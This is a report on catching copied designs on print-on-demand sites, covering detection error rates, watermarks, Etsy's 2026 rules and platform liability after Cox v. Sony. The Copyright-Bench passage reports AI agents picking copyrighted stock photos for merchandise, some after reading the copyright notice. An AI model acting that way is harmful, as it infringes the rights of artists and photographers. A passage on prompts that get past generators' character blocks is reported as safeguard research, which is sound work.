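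EditTrack did worse with an editing program it hadn't seen in training. It still caught 91% of that program's edits, but it wrongly flagged 22% of the unedited pairs. New image models come out frequently, so a platform would often have to screen edits from programs its detector wasn't trained on. *Measuring Similarity between Artistic and AI Generated Images using Siamese Neural Networks* (2026) built a much larger set of 81,444 AI versions of paintings, but one image model made them all, so a detector trained on them could have the same weakness.

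EditTrack is also expensive. Each comparison requires ten new images, which would cost about 25 cents at 2.5 cents an image. Comparing a day's 10,000 uploads with 1,000 protected designs would cost $2.5 million. A platform could afford to use EditTrack only on pairs that a cheaper method had already picked out, so it would never check a knockoff that the fingerprint missed.

### Why many flags would be wrong

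Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when copies are rare. As an invented example, suppose 1% of a marketplace's 100 million listings are copies, and a detector catches 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would correctly flag 950,000 listings and wrongly flag 990,000.

| | Copies | Other listings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950,000 | 990,000 |
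| Not flagged | 50,000 | 98,010,000 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, so automatically removing every flagged listing would take down more honest listings than copies. Staff would need about 65,000 hours to review the flags at two minutes each, compared with 3.3 million hours to check every listing. The detector is therefore much more useful for choosing which listings staff should review than for deciding which to remove.

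In this example, reducing false flags helps more than catching more copies. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest listings instead of 1%, 91% of its flags would be right. Catching every copy instead of 95% would add only 50,000 correct flags, and about half of all flags would still be wrong. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common copies are. If 10% of the listings were copies, 91% of the original detector's flags would be right. Since the share of copies on print-on-demand sites is unknown, a platform can't tell how often its flags are right until it checks a sample by hand.

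The hypothetical detector is also better than the real ones that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested. At a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of unregistered pictures, the best fingerprinting method found 76% of the altered photographs, none of which was a redrawing.

False matches increase with the number of reference images. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, checking an upload against all 75 million designs in Articore's catalogue would produce 7.5 false matches on average. At 10,000 uploads a day, that would be about 75,000 false matches daily. Checking the same uploads against a list of 10,000 protected designs would produce about ten a day. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that keeping false matches to 1% of searches in a catalogue of ten million would require an error rate of one in a billion, which is too low for their benchmark to measure.

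Near-duplicates, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, are common in product catalogues and make copies even harder to catch. The researchers had removed most of these before scoring. When they left them in and counted them as separate products, nearly every method found only 17% to 24% of altered images, because the threshold had to be strict enough to exclude the near-duplicates. An artist who sells one heron design in five colors creates the same problem, although a platform could avoid much of it by treating one seller's variations as a single design.

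### What a match can't show

Even an accurate system can't catch a copy without an original to compare it with. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for assessing copyright risk in image generators, assumes that a copyright holder has already found a suspicious image and identified the work it resembles. Most of the tests above also start with a known original. Independent artists have seldom supplied originals, and Redbubble's screening list of 477 rights holders probably included few of these artists.

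A platform could use its existing catalogue as the reference, which would cover every artist who sells there and require no paperwork. But if the illustrator sells the heron only on her own website, a copier can be the first to upload it to Redbubble. When she opens a shop there later, the system would flag her drawing as the copy. Something similar may have happened to the enamel pin maker whose listings Etsy removed.

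Upload dates show only who posted a design on a given platform first. Similarity doesn't show whether the seller has a license. For example, an illustrator might have sold one to a zoo's gift shop. A nineteenth-century print of a heron may match hundreds of other listings, all of them lawful because its copyright has expired.

A high similarity score doesn't mean the law forbids the resemblance. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared AI-generated images with human paintings and flagged any that were closer to a painting than 99% of human works in the same style were to each other. Every flagged image showed a different subject from the painting it matched. Five matched a religious scene by Correggio, sharing its warm colors and painterly texture but not its composition. Copyright law would generally allow that kind of resemblance.

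In *The Art That Poses Back* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), twelve artists graded ChatGPT's imitations of their own work and found them much closer to the originals in color and texture than in composition and concept. A screening system that gives color and texture a lot of weight will therefore tend to flag style imitations but miss a knockoff that keeps the original's pose and changes its colors.

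A single overall similarity score doesn't show how much of an image was copied. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) measured how much of each generated image came from an existing picture. Among pairs that an automated similarity measure gave its top rating, the reused share ranged from 4% to 93%. A moderator who sees only that rating can't tell a near-complete copy from a new picture of the same subject.

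*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) had an AI model apply the legal test directly to writing under EU law. The model was reliable when similarity was very high or very low but less reliable in between, where human experts also disagree. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, so the results don't show whether a court would agree. Many knockoffs fall in the middle range of similarity, and sellers who know that a platform screens uploads can change a design until it passes.

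### Screening when an image is made or chosen

A company that runs an image generator can refuse to draw protected characters, which would stop some knockoffs before anyone lists them. Blocking the characters' names isn't enough, because a description can also produce them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 characters on a generator without such a block. It produced about 60% of them from their names and about 48% from 60-word descriptions without the names. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to get Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused the names but could still draw characters from descriptions.

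Liu and colleagues found the same weakness a year later. When prompts named no protected work, CopyJudge gave DALL·E 3's cartoon images an average infringement score of 0.78 out of 1 and its artworks 0.70. The researchers had looked for prompts that had this effect, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users run into it. Rewriting the prompts to avoid protected features cut the scores to 0.55 and 0.43.

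Refusal rates alone can therefore make a generator look safer than it is. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* checks whether the generated pictures contain recognizable protected material, not only exact copies of training images. Such checks mostly protect famous characters, so they would not lead a generator to refuse a request for a design like a heron in a yellow raincoat at a bus stop.

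Sellers can also have an AI agent choose existing images. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave agents built on 11 models 200 pictures to choose from for jobs that included designing shirts and caps for a print-on-demand service. Half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted stock photographs that looked much the same. The two sets differed in the copyright notice in each file's metadata (information stored with the picture), which the agents could open. The table shows how often the agents chose a copyrighted picture for the merchandise.

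| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | In a hurry | In a hurry and told not to worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3% | 6.6% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.9% | 11.3% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | 9.6% | 41.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.8% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.8% |

An agent choosing at random would pick a copyrighted picture about half the time. Without a reminder to respect copyright, Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance, and the other agents did only somewhat better. The reminder cut the rate at which agents picked copyrighted pictures by half or more. A company that sells design agents could include it by default at almost no cost.

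Telling agents not to worry about licenses made the four models with publicly available weights, including Llama 4 Scout, choose copyrighted pictures more often, but made the seven proprietary models choose them less often than when nobody mentioned copyright. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licenses may prompt the proprietary models to check.

People did better than the agents when told to respect copyright, but the comparison is rough. The study had 176 human participants across three jobs and four sets of instructions. If it divided them evenly, each group had about 15 people, and the 6.6% is one person. The newest models in the test date from December 2025, so current agents may do better than those tested.

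Hui and colleagues reviewed 100 cases in which an agent chose a copyrighted picture. In about 45, the agent had never opened the metadata. In about 25, it had read the notice but used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already licensed everything in the project folder, and sometimes because it lost track after looking at many other files.

Many models chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often when the researchers removed the copyright notices from the files. A drawing saved from an artist's shop page may well have no notice, which would leave even a careful agent with little to check.

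## Whether provenance marks and AI labels help

Provenance marks attach a record of an image's history to the image, which a platform or a careful AI agent could check. Some record that an AI tool made the image, and others record who published it and when. The law now requires many image generators to add the AI mark, but no one can tell from that mark whether the seller copied the design.

### How the marks work

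An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels. An image generator adds it while making the image or just afterwards, using a secret key that determines which pixels to change and by how much. A detector with the right key can check whether the pattern is there. Google has put a watermark called SynthID in images from its generators since 2023.

Some watermarks carry a short message, such as a number identifying the generator. *The Stable Signature* (2023), by Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, describes one that hides 48 bits. In an unmarked picture, about 24 of the 48 would match the expected message by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 to match, an unmarked picture passes about once in three million checks. A marked picture still passes if editing flips up to seven bits.

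Content Credentials are a signed record stored in the image file next to the pixels. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021. When the illustrator exports her heron, her software records the program, the date, the edits and any use of AI. It adds a hash of the image, a code that changes if any byte does, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

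The signature doesn't show that the record is true. A copier can open a stolen drawing in the same software and sign it too.

### What survives ordinary handling

| What happens to the image | Invisible watermark | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a site that compresses it | Usually survives | Lost unless the site keeps them |
| Screenshot | Often survives | Lost |
| Cropping or recoloring | Depends on the method and the amount | Kept only if the editing program supports them |
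| Printing on a shirt | Uncertain | Lost |

OpenAI adds metadata called Content Credentials to its images, but warns that most social media sites strip it on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test didn't include any shops. Print-on-demand shops could also lose the metadata when they make product pictures. Redbubble generates new pictures of each design on its products, and these would carry the original's Content Credentials only if Redbubble copied them over.

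Watermarks hold up better because they are part of the picture. Fernandez and colleagues cropped images to a tenth of their content and still detected the mark in over 90% of them, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. That result doesn't apply directly to a product preview, which shrinks the design and bends it around a folded shirt. The fingerprinting methods that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested did much worse when the picture was only part of a larger one, and a watermark detector may have similar trouble.

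Watermarks can also survive printing, at least on paper. In *StegaStamp* (2020), Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng hid 100-bit messages in pictures, reproduced them with three printers and three screens, and photographed the results with three cameras. Their software recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits across 1,890 photographs. Marks are harder to read from cotton, which has a coarse weave and stretches. An illustrator would want to read a mark from a shirt mainly when she doesn't know who printed it, because the platform and the printer already have the file.

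Developers can combine the two techniques. If uploading a file strips its signed record, software can read an identifying number from the watermark and fetch a stored copy of the record from a database. This works only if someone maintains the database and the platform checks it. A determined person can usually remove either kind of mark, so a missing mark is weak evidence about a design's origin.

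### An AI mark is not evidence of copying

Suppose five sellers upload designs on the same day.

| Upload | Copied from the illustrator? | AI mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Her heron file, saved from her shop | Yes | No |
| Her heron, redrawn by a generator that adds marks | Yes | Yes, if it survives |
| Her heron, redrawn by a generator that doesn't | Yes | No |
| A new badger from a generator that adds marks | No | Yes, if it survives |
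| A seller's own hand-drawn badger | No | No |

A platform that removed every marked design would take down one copy and one honest badger, and leave two copies on sale.

Marks could still help a platform decide what to check first if copies were more common among AI images. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 uploads in a day, of which 4,000 carry AI marks and 100 are copies. If 40 of the copies carry marks, 1% of both marked and unmarked uploads are copies, so the marks don't help the platform choose. If 80 of the copies carry marks, 2% of marked uploads are copies, compared with 0.3% of the rest. Checking marked uploads first would then make sense, although 98% of them would still not be copies.

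A mark can even mislead people about the use of AI. In 2024 Meta used metadata to label pictures on its sites "Made with AI", and photographers complained that small retouches to real photographs triggered the label. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". If an illustrator used an AI tool to clean up the edges of a hand-drawn heron, the drawing could get the same label as one generated from a prompt.

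Content Credentials let software list the images used to make a new one. If a copier put the illustrator's heron into an AI editor that kept such a list, the new file could provide evidence of copying by identifying her drawing as a source. But a deliberate copier has good reason to use a different editor, so this would mostly catch people who didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

### Marking the original instead

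An artist can mark her work before anyone copies it. Suppose the illustrator hides an identifying number in the heron file. If Redbubble checked uploads for that kind of watermark, it would know the file was hers without comparing it with 75 million other designs, even if a copier had uploaded it first. Image matching can't establish whose file it is, because it shows only that two pictures are alike.

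A designer's watermark would mainly catch exact copies. A knockoff redrawn by hand has new pixels and no trace of the mark. The designer also can't mark files that are already online, which a copier could use instead. And the platform would need a detector for the particular watermark the designer chose.

A signed record with a trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. If a designer's record is from January and the other seller has nothing earlier than June, she has a good argument that she came first. It is not proof, because someone else could have signed an unsigned copy before she signed hers. Adobe introduced a free app in 2025 that can sign as many as 50 images at a time.

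Her name in the metadata may also have legal value. US law forbids knowingly removing information that identifies a copyright owner if the person removing it knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Courts have generally allowed these claims without a copyright registration, which would make them attractive to small artists, who seldom register. But she would have to show that the seller removed her name, and sites strip metadata so routinely that the seller may never have had it.

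To keep its DMCA safe harbor, a platform must accommodate, and not interfere with, "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify their works. These measures must come from a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers. No watermark or metadata format has gained that status, so a platform can strip a signed provenance record without losing the safe harbor.

Registering designs with the platform may be the most practical option. Redbubble already screens uploads for a few hundred rights holders. If individual artists could register their drawings too, its software could compare new uploads, including recolored copies and some knockoffs, with the originals. The system would need a way to handle false claims, since a copier could register the heron drawing first and then have the illustrator's own listing removed. Having staff review disputed matches would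 cost more than removing them automatically but would avoid some of those mistakes.

### Glaze and style imitation

Glaze, a free tool from a University of Chicago laboratory, makes small changes to a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. In 2023 the main worry was that people would train a generator on a few dozen works by one artist to produce new pictures in that artist's style. In *Glaze* (2023), Shan, Cryan and colleagues reported that the tool disrupted such imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, based partly on ratings by artists.

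In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found that imitators could get around Glaze and similar tools with little effort. A year later, another team announced LightShed, which recognized with 99.98% accuracy pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the Chicago laboratory. Glaze's developers had warned early on that it was not a permanent solution. Artists can use better methods to protect new pictures as those methods appear, but they can't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

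Glaze was also aimed at style imitation, which takedown notices don't cover because copyright generally allows it. It did nothing to stop exact copying, because a protected design can still be printed on a shirt.

### Marking laws in Europe and California

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems must add machine-readable marks identifying the images those systems generate as artificial. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and changed the timetable. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems that reached the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones had until December 2, so the requirement now applies to both.

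The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. It also describes what people who use AI must label, which is limited to deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest. A seller whose design is a cartoon heron in a raincoat therefore has nothing to label. The marking duty falls on the generator's supplier and doesn't require a marketplace to read or preserve the marks.

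California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in each image with the provider's name, the system, the date and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for detecting their own output. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

The date in the hidden disclosure could help an artist more than the AI label. If the illustrator published her heron design in January and a seller's version has a generation date in March, the seller can't plausibly claim to have made the design first.

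Starting January 1, 2027, AB 853 also requires large online platforms to check content for provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. The amendment defines these platforms as social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Pinterest probably fits this definition, but a print-on-demand marketplace doesn't obviously qualify. A mark might therefore survive on the site where a copier finds a picture and disappear on the site where they sell it.

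From the same date, the amendment bars sites that host downloadable generators from knowingly offering ones that don't add the disclosures. That should reduce the supply of unmarked images over time, but people will still have the generators they've already downloaded.

### Etsy's October 2026 rules

Etsy relies mainly on sellers to disclose AI use. The June 2025 version of its Creativity Standards allowed art that a seller made with an AI generator from "original prompts" if the listing description disclosed this. On October 22, 2026, Etsy kept this rule and added restrictions, which *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules* (Morton, 2026) describes in detail.

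Etsy no longer lets sellers use AI to write functional instructions, such as knitting patterns, recipes, woodworking plans and manuals. A listing for a crochet pattern must also show a real finished object that someone made by following it. Etsy reasons that a buyer may put hours of work and a bag of wool into a faulty pattern before finding the error. Kara Lynne, a full-time creator quoted in Creative Bloq's *Etsy's crackdown on AI slop is welcome*, complained of buying a pattern that made no sense and didn't match the promised result.

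Etsy still allows AI art but not fully automated listings. Sellers must prompt, select and contribute creatively to each item. Morton points out that Etsy doesn't say how much human involvement is enough, or whether the ban affects the outside listing tools Etsy supports. Etsy has also barred the sale of AI prompt bundles since 2024.

Etsy now requires most listings to include at least one unedited photograph of the real item in a real setting. Sellers can't crop, straighten or brighten that photograph, though they can edit the others, even with AI, if the result is accurate. The rule affects sellers who have never used generative AI, and Etsy hasn't explained how it will tell deliberate edits from a camera's automatic processing. Rijo notes that Etsy gave no start date in its announcement and didn't explain what happens to existing listings.

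Print-on-demand sellers are largely exempt from Etsy's photo rule. According to Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026), people who put their own original designs on standard products such as shirts and mugs may use mock-ups, if they have the right to use the photographs. The July 2024 version of Etsy's *Listing Image Requirements* already included this exception. It covers only original designs, but a reviewer can't tell from a mock-up whether the seller drew the design, so copiers can also avoid buying a sample of each design to photograph.

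Etsy said its main reason was buyers' trust. Many active buyers say they can't tell which items involve AI, and Etsy lists this among the top three things that keep them from shopping there more often. James Ossman, Etsy's vice president of customer operations, rejected a complete ban on AI because it would treat helpful and misleading uses alike. According to Rijo, Etsy also argued that nearly 90% of its sellers run their shops alone and can use AI for routine work.

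At a question-and-answer session in November 2025, someone asked Kruti Patel Goyal, then Etsy's incoming chief executive, whether the company would require sellers to disclose AI use or let buyers filter out AI products. Value Added Resource's *Incoming Etsy CEO Says AI Will Help Sellers* reports that she compared AI to earlier technologies such as the loom. Sellers in the chat worried about altered pictures, a flood of digital products, and the use of AI to enforce the rules.

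### What Etsy's rules do about copying

The AI rules do little to prevent copying. A seller can write an original prompt by describing the illustrator's heron to a generator in their own words. If the seller then picks the closest result and discloses the use of AI, the listing can meet every AI requirement and still infringe her copyright. The rules don't apply to a seller who uploads her actual file, because that seller hasn't used AI.

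Both sellers would break other rules. Etsy requires sellers to use their own designs, and its Creativity Standards specifically exclude a scan or collection of someone else's work. Etsy can remove such a listing without a notice from the artist, but its staff would first have to know that the design was hers.

Etsy's ban on full automation could help indirectly by making copiers spend time on each design. By the earlier estimate, spending two minutes per design would triple the time a knockoff must stay up to break even, from five days to 15. But Etsy would have to detect automation, and a design chosen by a bot looks the same as one a person chose in ten seconds.

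Copiers can also appear to meet the photo rule by using someone else's photograph. Sataua describes a buyer who paid $4.38 to an Etsy shop called WoodGears for picnic-table plans. The plans were for a different table and were free on a cedar trade group's website. The listing's photograph belonged to Dan's Outdoor Furniture, which said it had never given permission. The shop refunded the buyer, who tried to alert Etsy, but the listing was still up about a year and a half after the purchase. Nobody has shown that AI was involved, and the photograph may well have been unedited.

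Andrei Hagiu, a Boston University business professor, told Sataua that finding out how someone made a product or image is costly and that enforcement will be imperfect. He suggests separating permission to sell on Etsy from certification. Provenance marks could help Etsy most here, since a surviving AI mark would be good evidence against a seller who hadn't disclosed AI use. For now, reports of possible AI misuse don't automatically lead to penalties. Radar Digital says that Etsy will first use the reports to improve its enforcement systems.

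Even if every seller disclosed AI use, some artists would be worse off. Sataua cites an artist who told NBC News in 2024 that AI-made pet portraits ranked above hers in search and sold for a fraction of her price. Etsy allows such portraits if sellers disclose that they used AI.

### The dispute over training

Sellers did leave Etsy that autumn, but over new AI training terms rather than the listing rules. Etsy published the terms on October 26, four days after announcing the rules, and they let Etsy and its partners train AI on whatever sellers upload. The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026) reports that many longtime owners said they had closed their shops because the terms exposed them to exploitation by AI companies.

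*Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026) profiles Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting-card artist who deleted his shop weeks before Christmas, after eight years and 11,200 sales. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-themed stationery, closed its shop after 13 years and 67,000 sales. The number of other sellers who left is unknown. Etsy reported 5.8 million active sellers for the third quarter, up 6.5%, but that quarter ended before the new terms came out.

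Ossman told sellers on November 16 that Etsy used AI for purposes such as detecting fraud and improving search, and that they still owned their work. A week later, Goyal said Etsy should have given them more context and published revised terms that take effect on December 16. Etsy now promises not to train AI on sellers' uploads to replace their creativity or make "copycat versions" of what they sell.

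The promise covers only a model's purpose, so a general image model that Etsy or a partner trained to produce advertisements could still learn the illustrator's herons, and someone might later use it to draw one. Morton (2026), in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash*, adds that the sentence about outside partners describes Etsy's purpose in working with them and doesn't expressly bind the partners. Etsy's license to use the content is perpetual and irrevocable. The revision dropped an earlier reference to sellers' opt-out rights, and Etsy hasn't identified a way for US sellers to opt out.

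## Whether liability rules can make platforms do more

Etsy wrote its own listing rules and training promise, and it can change both. Artists and brands have long argued that platforms would search harder for copies if they had to pay for the ones they missed. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced the threat of copyright liability, mostly for companies that only host other people's listings.

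### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal music sharing to particular internet connections, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and considered cutting a customer off after 13 notices. In that period it ended service to 32 subscribers for infringement and to hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it identified.

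A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 a work. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court reversed the liability ruling on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

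Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the company induced infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it marketed its software as a tool for copying music. The owner can also prove it by showing that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it knows that a customer infringes and does too little about it.

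Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but rejected the two-part limit. She argued that earlier decisions had left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it may be liable for the shooting. She thought the record companies couldn't prove such intent here, but she objected that the majority's rule would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to a customer whose last provider had cut him off for piracy.

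Thomas and Sotomayor also disagree about the repeat-infringer condition of the DMCA safe harbor. Sony argued that Congress would not have offered protection to companies that close repeat infringers' accounts unless companies that kept those accounts open could be liable. Thomas answered that the DMCA only creates defenses, and that failing to qualify for one doesn't make a company liable. Sotomayor replied that this makes the safe harbor obsolete for internet providers, since they no longer need it.

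The condition also gives POD companies less incentive than it used to. A company that only hosts listings now faces less risk of contributory liability, so it gains less by closing accounts. A company that prints the goods may not get the safe harbor anyway, as Zazzle found.

### What an artist can still claim

A POD platform sells many lawful designs and tells its users not to infringe, so an artist will rarely be able to prove contributory copyright infringement under the new test. She has other claims, most of which *Cox* did not change.

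| Claim against the platform | What the owner must show | Effect of *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright | The platform induced copying, or its service has no substantial lawful use | Much harder to prove |
| Vicarious copyright | The platform profits directly from the copying and has the right and ability to supervise the copier | None |
| Direct copyright | The platform itself made or sold the copy | None |
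| Contributory trademark | The platform induced infringement, or kept serving a seller it knew or had reason to know was infringing | None so far |

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the appeals court had rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A POD company's income does depend on copying, because the company takes a share of the price of every copied shirt it sells.

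An Ohio federal judge applied this distinction to print-on-demand on October 14, 2026. Weekend Warrior Clothing, a T-shirt seller, had sued Amazon over shirts sold through Merch on Demand, formerly Merch by Amazon. The direct and vicarious infringement claims will go to trial (McDermott, 2026, *Judge Says Amazon Must Face Direct and Vicarious Copyright Claims*), but the judge dismissed the contributory claim (IPWatchdog, *Posts in Copyright Litigation*). The same judge dismissed Weekend Warrior's separate suit accusing Google of advertising infringing shirts (Law360, *Google Beats T-Shirt Co.'s Suit, Amazon Still Facing IP Claims*). Amazon may still win at trial, but after *Cox* the company that sells and prints the shirt looks much more exposed to liability than the one that advertises it.

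Direct claims are also unreliable. Joseph Tomelleri, the illustrator who had sued Zazzle, also sued SunFrog and lost. The judge summarized the local rule as requiring proof that the company copied "intentionally and knowingly", according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Print-on-Demand Service Defeats Fish Illustrator's Copyright Claim* (2024), although direct liability normally doesn't require knowledge. Pixels, which runs the art-print site Fine Art America, won a different copyright trial because it was not integrated enough with its printers. Goldman's *Print-on-Demand Services Face More Legal Woes* (2024) describes that result and a newer suit in which the buyer's prints arrived in a FineArtAmerica box. Goldman expects the surviving companies to restructure as marketing agencies that leave the legal risk to uploaders and printers.

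Ordinary marketplaces can face direct claims too. The designer Roxana Russell sued Walmart over copies of her sculptural lamps that an outside vendor sold through Walmart's site, and she won a jury verdict. In June 2025 a divided Ninth Circuit upheld part of that verdict in *Russell v. Walmart Inc* (2025), leaving Walmart liable for the lamp design but not for Russell's photograph of the lamp. Heslin Rothenberg Farley & Mesiti's *Federal Court Issues Ruling Related to Preventing Copyright Infringement by Online Retailers* attributes the difference to how much control Walmart had.

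### The trademark test

The trademark rule that *Tiffany v. eBay* applied to online listings comes from *Inwood Labs* (1982), a Supreme Court case about drug makers. *Cox* didn't mention that rule, so for now the illustrator's "Wet Heron" label gives her a stronger claim than her drawing does against a platform that ignores her.

That reverses the order of 1984, when the Supreme Court called the trademark test narrower than the copyright test. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, expect the mismatch to put pressure on *Inwood*. They argue that judges created both doctrines from the same common law and that a marketplace has the same trouble policing both kinds of infringement. They think courts might keep liability for ignoring specific infringers but drop the "reason to know" part, which has supported cases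 against flea markets and landlords who knew generally that their tenants sold fakes.

They advise brands to register trademarks, report particular sellers in detail and keep sending notices when a platform does nothing. Few illustrators can afford that, and it doesn't help against copies that omit the brand name. By the summer, no court had settled whether the *Cox* standard governs trademark claims. In a July 2026 case about a landlord, a judge in Washington noted the standard but found no need to decide the question.

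### How courts have read the ruling

A plaintiff named Lee, who had no lawyer, sued eBay over karaoke machines that he said contained his songs. eBay had apparently removed the listings he reported, but he wanted it to stop the machines from being relisted, as most creators who report copies do. In July 2026 a California court dismissed the case. It found that eBay had not induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and held that being able to remove listings doesn't give eBay the practical ability to stop its sellers from infringing.

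Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* points out that courts had routinely refused such "staydown" demands before *Cox*, and that eBay would probably have won without it. With *Cox*, eBay won before the expensive stage of the case. The court dismissed Lee's claims against YouTube in August. A plaintiff with good lawyers might do better, particularly on vicarious liability, because the eBay ruling didn't discuss eBay's commission on each sale.

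Ignoring notices altogether is riskier. Photographer Michael Grecco's company sent Twitter more than 100 notices and says Twitter did nothing. Six days after *Cox*, another California judge let the claims go ahead, noting that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) cautions that the judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowing about infringement and doing too little about it is not enough to make a company liable, so an appeals court might disagree.

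Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a case in which authors accuse Nvidia of supplying scripts whose only purpose was to download a dataset containing pirated books. The judge considered the scripts separately from the larger software package around them. If other courts do the same, an artist might have a claim against someone who sells software for copying drawings from social media and listing them on shirts, even if that software is bundled with ordinary shop tools.

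Marketplaces also promote listings, which Cox had no reason to do. Before *Cox*, a New York judge allowed a suit by the owner of "Baby Shark" that accused Alibaba of buying the owner's trademarks as search keywords and featuring counterfeits in promotional emails. White & Case's *The Cox effect* says similar facts might still let a court infer intent, at least early in a case. It advises platforms to keep answering notices and to keep advertising automated and neutral, since an employee who picks out an infringing listing to promote could create evidence of intent. The advice is legally sensible, but it gives companies a reason not to have anyone look at a design before advertising it.

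Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony*, sees a possible way to bring screening back into the law. The evidence of inducement in the Grokster case included the company's failure to develop filters. But the Supreme Court said in that case, and repeated in *Cox*, that failing to prevent infringement can't establish liability by itself. A platform that advertises to people looking for copies and also refuses to filter would risk liability, but one that merely screens badly probably wouldn't.

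Most marketplaces will probably keep removing reported listings. A lawyer quoted in Jahner's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* expects "any respectable marketplace" to do so, partly because enforcement is good business. The Cox ruling is more likely to affect how much platforms spend on dealing with repeat infringers and searching for copies, which rights holders can't easily see.

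### Congress and the SHOP SAFE bill

Congress could reverse *Cox* by writing its own standard for contributory liability. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. So far, bills have focused on other measures. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced on September 24 the DEFEND IP Act, which targets foreign digital piracy. The House and Senate bills would let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. A separate bill, which the Senate has passed, would let customs officers share details of suspected counterfeit shipments with brands and marketplaces, according to Law360's *Senate OKs Bill Letting CBP Share Counterfeit Shipment Data*.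 None of these bills would affect a copied design that a US printer puts on a shirt for a US buyer.

The SHOP SAFE Act comes closer. Four House members introduced a version, H.R. 8684, in June 2024, but it expired with the Congress in January 2025. It would have made marketplaces liable for sellers' counterfeits of goods that could affect health or safety, unless the marketplace took steps such as verifying sellers, screening listings before they appeared and closing repeat offenders' accounts. *The SHOP SAFE Act Would Improve Consumers' Online Shopping Experience* (2024), from the Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, supports the Act as a way to make platforms responsible for vetting products. The council still listed the Act among its key issues in November 2026, when it published *What Holiday Shoppers Need to Know About Counterfeits*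 (2026).

Even if Congress passed it, the 2024 text would do little for most illustrators, because it covers registered trademarks and not copied drawings. It might still change what POD companies do, because a company that had to build a system to check sellers and screen uploads for logos could choose to add artists' designs to it fairly cheaply.

### Duties set by regulation

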